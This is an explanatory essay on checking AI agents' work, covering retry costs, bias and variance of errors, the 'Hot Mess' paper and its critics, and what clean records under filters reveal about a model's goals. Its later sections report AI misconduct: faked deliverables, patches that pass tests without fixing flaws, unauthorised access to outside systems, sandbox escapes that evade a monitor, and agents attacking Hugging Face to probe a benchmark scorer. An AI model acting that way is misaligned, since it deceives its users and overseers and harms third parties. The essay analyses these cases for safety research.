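Without any check, the better model is worth its price once an error costs more than about $17. If the cheap model has a weak check, that threshold rises to about $35. With a good check, the cheap model beats a single attempt by the better one whatever an error costs, because it is cheaper to run and more often right. Above about $132 per error, the shop should pay for both the better model and the good check.

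The table leaves out the cost of building the check. If an error costs $50, a good check saves the shop $3.43 per refund compared with its next best option, so a check that costs $20,000 to build pays for itself after about 5,800 refunds. A shop with 200 refunds a year should buy the better model instead. The table also makes retries look better than they are, because it treats every refund as equally hard.

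### What falling prices change

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later.

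Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at about five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work in which the expected cost of one correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only threefold on another. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work.

If every price in the shop's example fell 13-fold while the cost of an error stayed the same, the thresholds would fall 13-fold too. The better model with a good check would then be the best choice whenever an error costs more than about $10, down from $132. Cheaper computing is therefore a reason to buy more checking and a better model.

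Retries become more worthwhile when only the cheap model's price falls. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A buyer could run Sol six times for the price of one attempt by Astra. But Astra had come out only about 11 weeks earlier, so a company that spent those weeks building a scaffold to bring a cheap model up to Astra's level could have got the same score by waiting for Sol. A check that works with any model, such as a comparison with the shop's order records, keeps more of its value than a prompt or voting rule fitted to one model's mistakes.

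Models with equal scores on an index can still perform differently on a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the same company's index of coding agents, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code.

The newest models can also be more expensive. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times its predecessor's price per token with the same Intelligence Index score, though *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that it needed only a third as many tokens for coding. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also cut the price of recently processed input by 60%, which should especially help agents because each call usually repeats most of the conversation so far.

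### When reviewers can't keep up

Clerks' wages don't fall as fast as model prices, so the clerks' time a better model saves can come to outweigh its extra cost. Suppose the shop processes 1,000 refunds a day and sends everything that the good check rejects to a clerk, without retrying. A clerk spends five minutes on each case and costs $30 an hour. The cheap model would produce 220 cases and 18 hours of reading a day, and the better model about 93 cases and less than eight hours. At the prices above, the better model would save $319 a day in clerks' time but cost $2,540 more to run. If model prices fell 13-fold in a year, it would cost only $195 more a day, which is less than it would save in clerks' time.

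Security researchers hit the same limit on a much larger scale in 2026. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Claude to look for security flaws in widely used software. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. The company said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate findings.

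*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck. By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them. Of those listed, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Most of the rest were duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that since September, the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

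Anthropic now offers maintainers a tool for sorting findings themselves and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. This shifts the work of checking reports to the maintainers but doesn't reduce it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

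The ledger probably understates what the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own dashboard, argues that critics misread some of the figures. It also points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without those fixes appearing in the ledger. But Anthropic says human validation is the limit, so a faster search alone won't produce many more fixes.

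Having a model write the fixes doesn't remove the need for review either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. Few patches fully closed the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, so an engineer who knew the code still had to read them. The models may well do better on simpler flaws.

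### How companies run their agents

Pan and colleagues asked builders how many steps their deployed agents take before a person intervenes. Of the 60 agents whose builders answered, 68% take at most ten steps and 47% take fewer than five. If each step has a 1% chance of error, an agent gets through ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and through five about 95% of the time.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed also limit their agents by fixing the order of the main steps in advance. One team's agent investigates technical incidents and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Agents that serve outside customers tend to have the tightest limits, such as needing a person's approval at critical steps.

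People also do much of the checking. Among 31 builders who described how they evaluate their agents' work, 74% use human review, 52% a model as judge and 42% rules written in code. Every interviewed team that uses a model judge combines it with human review. Some teams send an expert the judge's low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest.

Most of these teams pay for both a better model and more checking rather than choosing between them. Seventeen of the 20 use closed models, often the best available at the time, and teams described the fees as negligible compared with the cost of expert staff such as doctors and senior engineers. The fees might matter more to retailers that handle thousands of small refunds.

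The survey probably describes what fairly careful teams did in 2025 better than what companies do now. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and finished collecting data in November 2025. Newer models can work much longer without help, and some of these companies may have loosened their limits since.

### Work that no program can check

Programmers can compile an agent's code and run tests on it within minutes. Most of the interviewed teams have no comparably fast check. For example, a team may discover the mistakes of an AI agent that handles insurance only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late.

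Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results from its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, methods that depend on cheap, accurate checks will help most where models are already strongest. Their evidence includes an experiment in which leading agents did open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

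Other groups have found similar weaknesses. METR's November 2026 update, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises from MIT Technology Review, found continuing exponential progress on some tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two averaged 65% of the available marks. In November, none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

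Results on the Remote Labor Index are more favourable. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

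A 16-fold rise in about a year shows that models can improve quickly on work that no program can grade. It doesn't show whether the gap is growing, because no common scale compares these projects with maths or coding tests. The projects also come with a client's brief, so an agent knows roughly what the client wants. Kapoor and colleagues' claim is better supported for work such as research, where part of the job is deciding what is worth doing.

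Scaffolds contributed to the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the July results, describes a loop in which a separate agent reviews the work as a demanding client would. This reviewer opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it finds no more faults or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work, though the models had also improved.

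Each project had a budget of up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, while the average project was worth about $600. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the cost would fall to about $360. These figures exclude the cost of finding the acceptable results among the failures.

Models can't yet take over that part reliably. Automated judges tried by the Center for AI Safety overstated GPT-5.5's pass rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. If a client relied on the judges' verdicts on GPT-5.5, nearly two in three accepted projects would be unacceptable, even if the judges had recognised every good one. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

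## Which errors repetition removes and which it leaves

A second attempt at that project might have produced a real 3D model or another set of faked images. Repetition removes only random errors, and you can't tell from a single run whether an error was random or systematic.

### Two agents that each fail 30% of the time

Suppose the shop tries two agents that each get 70% of refunds right. Agent A's errors are random, so it has a 30% chance of getting any request wrong. Agent B's errors are systematic. It refunds the list price whenever the customer used a voucher, as 30% of the shop's customers do, and gets every other request right.

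| Method | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 | 84% | 70% |
| Majority of 25 | 98% | 70% |
| Up to 5 attempts with a perfect check | 99.8% | 70% |
| All 5 attempts right | 17% | 70% |

The figures for A assume that attempts are independent. The majority-vote figures also assume the worst case, in which all of A's wrong answers to a request match. A vote over 25 attempts removes 94% of A's failures and none of B's. Even with a perfect check, retrying doesn't correct B's errors, because each retry produces the same wrong amount.

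Yet B looks better on some measures of reliability. The Princeton study's consistency formula gives B a perfect score of 1 and A only 0.16.

The shop can tell A from B by running each request twice. On 42% of requests, one of A's runs will be right and the other wrong, while B's two runs will always be either both right or both wrong.

Real agents make both kinds of error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes across runs. In the other 77.5%, the model always succeeded or always failed. More runs would probably reveal some more mixed pairs, but repetition can't help much with a task that a model fails nearly every time.

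### Bias and variance

Statisticians call systematic error bias and random error variance, and relate them by the formula

error = bias² + variance

Take a request that an agent gets right with probability p. Score each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and measure the error as the average squared distance from 1. The three terms are then

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

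For Agent A, p is 0.7 on every request, so its error of 0.30 is 0.09 bias² plus 0.21 variance. For Agent B, p is 0 on voucher orders and 1 on all other requests, so its average error of 0.30 is entirely bias². The random share of the error, meaning variance divided by error, is 70% for A and zero for B.

Agent A's errors are random, but it still has some bias in this sense because its average score is 0.7 rather than 1. Averaging many attempts would not remove that bias, but a vote can, because it returns the most common answer instead of an average.

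Another way of splitting error into bias and variance fits voting better. It sets the bias on a question to 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and to 0 if it is right. Agent A then has no bias, and B has a bias of 1 on every voucher order. When the most common answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, variance lowers the error, because any different answer is correct. Voting removes those correct answers, so it can make a model less accurate.

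The two-run test can also be used to estimate the variance, by halving the share of requests on which one run is right and the other wrong. If an agent fails 30% of the time and its runs differ in correctness on 10% of requests, the estimated variance is 0.05, so only about a sixth of the error is random.

### Failures that survive a vote

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found real models that behave much like Agent B. They took school maths problems and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered every version many times, and the researchers counted a version as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

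On some problems, one detail accounted for most of the failures:

- In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, it worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
- In a problem about fruit, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35. It repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.
- In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio included one cup of water. It then converted cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

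Failures became more concentrated as Kim and colleagues added votes, because voting removed random errors and left systematic ones. The pattern was weaker on some problems, and they excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse.

Concentrated failures are easier to study. By sampling mostly from the versions that tended to fail, the researchers could estimate a failure rate as precisely as with random sampling, using up to 156 times fewer model calls. A shop that finds a few wrong refunds should likewise test more orders that resemble them. If the errors all involve vouchers, a few lines of code for voucher orders will prevent more of them than another 20 votes.

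### The Hot Mess of AI

The same split bears on whether a very capable AI system that fails will do so by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The evidence was a small survey covering 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

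Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, worked largely through a research programme at Anthropic. For each model and set of questions, they calculated

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

This is the random share of the error. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors on every attempt, and 1 if its errors are all inconsistent. Variance here means how much one trained model's results vary between attempts at the same task, whereas in classical statistics it usually means how much results change when a model is retrained.

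The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. All date from 2025 or earlier and are much less capable than current models.

| Task | What counted as correct | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | The right option | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) | Passing every unit test | 30 per bug |
| Safety questions, for example about being switched off | The answer with the desired safety property | 30 per question |
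| Imitating a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface | Reaching the lowest point | 4,096 starting points |

The clearest result is that the random share of a model's errors rose with the average length of its reasoning about a question. This share also rose with the number of actions an agent took when working on a software bug.

Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the random share was much higher in the longer half. They found a similar result on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

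Allowing a model more reasoning had a weaker effect in the opposite direction, improving accuracy and slightly reducing the random share for every model tested except Sonnet 4. This fits Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often when a model's reasoning mode is on. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model's answer is unstable and could well change on another attempt.

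Model size had mixed effects on how random the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a smaller share of their errors was random, but on the hardest ones that share stayed level or rose slightly, though the results were noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so a larger share of the bigger models' error was random.

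### What averaging removed

The team also tested repetition directly by having o4-mini answer each GPQA science question 320 times. In each answer, the model gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one. The team then averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten separate groups of the same size.

Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 32 answers left about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer. The bias didn't change, though it fell slightly under a second way of measuring both terms. Hägele and colleagues attribute that drop to an adjustment they made to avoid probabilities of zero.

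If averaging worked the same way for Agent A, its error would change as follows:

| Attempts averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.195 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.026 | 0.116 | 23% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.097 | 7% |

The falling random share means that more averaging would achieve little, because nearly all the remaining error is systematic.

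Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone. They expect other error-correction methods to reduce the random share of errors too, but they tested only averaging and allowing models more reasoning.

### Accidents or wrong goals

From these results, Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

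The conclusion does not hold for a goal that developers train into a model by mistake. The researchers divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible on their tasks, where the right answer was clear. Where it is large, they worry that it will dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. They therefore want relatively more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developers wanted.

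### The critics and the replies

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has a random share of nearly 100%, although it hardly ever fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has a random share of zero. The random share doesn't show how effectively either model could pursue a goal.

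The researchers accepted part of this. One of them replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post, which the team had written more hurriedly than the paper, and revised it.

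But Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper and its relevance to safety. If a model's errors are mostly random, any goal it pursues against its training will probably vary between copies and from moment to moment. That would be better than many copies all pursuing the same wrong goal. This argument is reasonable for risks that depend on sustained effort or cooperation between copies, but it is less reassuring when one bad action is enough to cause harm, such as deleting a company's only backup.

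The claim about model size is the weakest part of the paper. RobertM pointed out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, the random share fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the evidence show a clear rise. Those two are the survey, which had 11 raters, and the imitation task, whose largest model had about five million parameters. Tests of language models gave mixed results, and the revised blog post fairly calls the relationship inconsistent.

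The finding about length is better supported, but its meaning is less clear, because even the comparison within each question has another possible explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a longer one can make several look plausible. The random share would then rise with length because of the questions themselves, and we would learn little from it about how models pursue goals.

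The random share of errors can also rise without any fall in systematic error. Suppose a model pursues a wrong goal on 2% of tasks, easy or hard, and makes random mistakes on 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the two kinds of error add up, the random share is 50% on easy tasks and 83% on hard ones, but the danger from the wrong goal is the same. Anyone assessing that danger needs to know the rate of systematic error as well as its share.

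Bias can come from a lack of ability or from a motive. In the imitation task, the small models missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, and there was no reason to suspect they had a different goal. RobertM argued that this kind of bias is therefore poor evidence about bias from motive, which is what people worry about in a very capable system. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can also produce a consistent tendency. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that measurements on small systems often extrapolate well to large ones, and expects such measurements to predict future errors better than thought experiments do.

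Two agents that show the same bias on voucher orders may need different fixes. An agent that can't apply the voucher rule will probably fail only at that rule, so one check there may be enough. An agent with a stable tendency to please customers at the shop's expense might overpay on vouchers, and then waive return deadlines once the scaffold blocks the overpayments.

RobertM also accused the paper of assuming that models don't hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model hiding its aims would show up as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Tests would reveal this bias only if they included situations in which the model acts on its aim.

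Random errors don't all have the same cause either. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, separates agents that lose track of information they were given, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have the information but weigh it wrongly. It proposes rerunning failed tasks, first with the important facts placed just before the decision and then with a prompt to ask for more information. Failures that persist through both tests would point to the model's values as the cause. The post predicts that the first cause is the most common, especially in long runs, but reports no experiment. The shop could easily try the first test by repeating the returns policy just before the agent decides.

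### Where an outside check has to look

The criticisms don't affect the basic result about repetition. A vote over repeated attempts returns whatever the model does most often, so it can't correct a stable unwanted tendency, whether the cause is inability or a misaligned goal. It can suppress an unwanted action that appears in only a minority of attempts.

An outside check can catch an error the model makes consistently, because the check compares the output with something other than the model's usual answer. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 300 wrong. In 250 of those, it refunds the list price to a customer who used a voucher. In the other 50, it refuses a refund for a parcel that arrived broken.

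| Method | Voucher errors caught, out of 250 | Wrongful refusals caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over any number of attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison of each refund with the amount paid | 250 | 0 |
| The same comparison, and a clerk who reads every refusal | 250 | 50, if the clerk makes no mistakes |

The check against the amount paid never runs on a refusal, because a refusal involves no payment. The shop's records would show no overpayments, but 50 customers would still have lost money. Retrying the 250 rejected refunds wouldn't help, because the agent would produce the same amounts again. A clerk or a separate piece of code has to finish those refunds.

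Random audits can find errors that nobody thought to look for. After the comparison removes the voucher errors, 750 decisions remain, and one in 15 is a wrongful refusal. A clerk who reads 100 of them at random will almost certainly see several. But if the agent mishandles only one kind of order, which makes up one in 5,000 orders, a sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of including one.

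## Whether a good record under checks tests the model's goals

A year of audits that find nothing wrong with the agent's refunds does not show that the model itself is trying to do what the shop wants. A model can produce correct refunds under checks for a year and still have misaligned goals, meaning that it tends to pursue outcomes its developers and users did not intend.

The argument has four steps:

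1. Checks select outputs. If the scaffold blocks a wrong refund or replaces it on a retry, that refund never appears among the finished work. The record therefore belongs to the model and the scaffold together.
2. Models with different goals can produce the same accepted outputs.
3. The record is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do where checks are absent, weaker or aimed at something else.
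4. Checks also make a model with misaligned goals more useful, so a company is more likely to deploy it.

None of this requires the model to hide anything. The fourth step applies equally to a clumsy model with no bad tendencies, and scaffolds are meant to make such models useful. The danger arises when a company deploys a model because of its record under one set of checks, then relies on that record when it gives the model a job with different checks.

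Developers already run the same model under different checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted users. A long harmless record for Fable would be weak evidence of how Mythos handles a cybersecurity task, because Fable rarely gets to attempt one.

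### Two models behind one filter

Suppose the shop has rented one of two models, with even odds, and doesn't know which. Model A mistakenly proposes to refund more than the customer paid in one request out of 10,000. Model B favours customers at the shop's expense and proposes such a refund in one request out of 100. A filter compares each proposed refund with the price paid, and a clerk settles any case it stops. After 1,000 requests, no overpayment has gone out.

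Let q be the share of requests on which the model proposes an overpayment, and d the share of those proposals that the filter stops. The chance of a clean record over n requests is

(1 − q(1 − d))^n

This chance for A, divided by the chance for B, is the factor by which a clean record should raise the odds that the shop has A.

| Overpayments the filter stops | Chance of a clean record with A | Chance of a clean record with B | Chance that the shop has A, given a clean record |
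|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.004% | 99.995% |
| 90% | 99% | 37% | 73% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 90% | 52% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 99% | 50.2% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The better the filter, the less we can learn about the model's goals from a clean record. If the filter were perfect, another million clean refunds would not change the odds that those goals are good.

The difference between the models matters when the job changes. If the shop lets the agent issue goodwill vouchers, which the filter doesn't check, Model B may give away far more than Model A would.

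In the same example, checks also affect whether the shop keeps using the model. Suppose the agent saves the shop $1 per request and an overpayment costs $150 on average. Without a filter, Model B's overpayments cost the shop $1.50 per request, which is more than the agent saves, so the shop would stop using it. A filter that stops 99% of the overpayments reduces that cost to 1.5 cents per request, so the shop keeps the model.

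Real records are usually more informative than this. A tendency to favour customers would probably also appear in the tone of the agent's messages or in other decisions that no filter corrects. Some evidence suggests that models behave worse where checks are weak. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, especially on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. These are mainly the impressions of one researcher, who notes that their way of using the models probably makes such problems more common and more visible. Sloppy work can also come from a lack of ability.

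### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers would say the shop should judge the whole system in the place where it will work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety and give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits. Research on frontier models is mostly about what the paper calls upstream safety, which covers dangers that aren't tied to one use, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

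In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For instance, telling whether a request for a refund notice comes from a shop or from a fraudster imitating it requires context that the model doesn't have.

On this view, the shop's clean record is the right evidence for its decision. If 1,000 refunds contain no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 0.3%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of refunds. That holds whatever the model's goals are, as long as future requests resemble past ones and the filter stays in place.

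Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme example of the idea, an app that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog". It doesn't matter what the model is thinking, because it can only give a verdict on a photo. That is true of this app, but a model with only two possible outputs can still do harm when more depends on them. An agent that can output only "refund" or "refuse" can't empty the shop's bank account, but it can refuse customers who should get a refund.

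Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is also about people who misuse a model. A misaligned goal is a different problem because it would be present in every system that uses the model. A developer whose model runs in thousands of systems can't test each of them, so it needs some evidence about the model itself. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

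The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has had to deal with both levels. In July 2026, models in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people unconnected to the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly, which is the system-level view. But AISI also investigated why the model acted as it did, since other users will run it in other environments.

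### What blocked attempts reveal

The shop can also look at the refunds the filter blocks. If the filter logs everything it stops, it will record about ten attempted overpayments per 1,000 requests from Model B and about one per 10,000 from Model A. With a few weeks of logs, the shop could tell the two models apart, which it could not do from years of clean refunds. This is a good reply to the first two steps of the argument, and it takes almost no extra work because the scaffold already has the rejected proposals.

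A log of blocked attempts still doesn't show why the model made them. A well-meaning model that misreads one voucher in a hundred would leave the same ten entries as Model B. The log also covers only the actions that the filter looks for, and a model might propose fewer bad actions where it expects a filter.

Someone also has to find the important entries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found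 no other cases as serious. This is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

Many developers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can help show whether a bad action was a mistake or intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do more without written reasoning can also leave less for a monitor to read.

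In another of the AISI tests, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of its runs, which are excluded from these figures. The figures measure ability, because the researchers had asked for the attempt. A lack of alarms is therefore becoming weaker evidence that nothing happened, whatever the model's goals.

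### When errors are cheap

If the shop can limit and correct the damage, it may not need to know the model's goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar setting in *Low stakes alignment*. Decisions are low-stakes when any small number of them matters little, so only average behavior over a long period counts.

Westover's *Low vs high stakes alignment* states the idea more formally. A setting is low-stakes if the difference in outcome between a model that acts badly once and well ever after and a model that always acts well never exceeds a small limit, whatever the bad action was. Developers also keep retraining the model on its recent actions, with a delay of perhaps one to three months.

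The shop can work out its own limit. If an agent can lose at most L dollars a day and someone will notice and stop bad conduct within D days, the total loss is at most

L × D

With refunds capped at $2,000 a day, the shop can lose at most $60,000 if it takes 30 days to notice a problem and $2,000 if it takes one. The limit is the same whether the model is careless, biased or deliberately trying to ruin the shop. For refunds, limiting losses seems a better use of the shop's effort than trying to establish the model's goals.

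The bound fails if nobody notices the problem. Customers who wrongly get no refund may go elsewhere, in which case D has no limit. The bound also doesn't apply to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the order history. A limit on each agent doesn't limit the total if a thousand agents make the same bad decision on the same day.

Christiano also meant the low-stakes setting for a narrower purpose, which was to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of making a model pursue that objective reliably in every situation. The setting includes retraining the model, whereas a scaffold leaves it unchanged. A shop that corrects each error with a new filter still has a model with the same tendencies, and has to be ready for the next error.

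### Motives and options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. Motivation control shapes what the system tries to do, and option control shapes what it can do. Payment caps, sandboxes and filters are forms of option control.

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* also considers rewarding a system for cooperating, so that cooperation serves the system's own values better than going rogue would. This method depends on the system's motives as well as its options, because a reward works only if it suits the motives the system already has. Carlsmith is more hopeful about motives that are short-term or easy to satisfy than about a long-term desire for ever more resources. Carlsmith suggests that controlling options is most promising for earlier, less capable systems, and that developers will need to combine it with shaping motives.

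Carlsmith's related essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which a system could actually succeed in going rogue. Motivation control has to work in those situations, but good option control removes them, so a record built up under it contains few or none. More precisely, the third step of the argument is that the shop's record consists of situations in which the model's goals made little difference.

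Developers can't get the missing evidence by giving a model a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to test it in safe situations that look dangerous and hope it behaves the same way when the danger is real.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models' goals separately from the company's safeguards. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If they did, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The first judgment rests partly on experience with earlier models, so Anthropic treats a good record as evidence about goals. But it also relies on how it trained the models and on tests designed to find misalignment.

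Incidents in cybersecurity tests had already made the company less certain when it wrote that report. The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that this is why the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". A very large number of ordinary sessions did not offset the evidence from a small number of runs with unusual freedom of action.

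### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a target program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models.

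The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's researchers later read the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, and they already had a way to produce the expected answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

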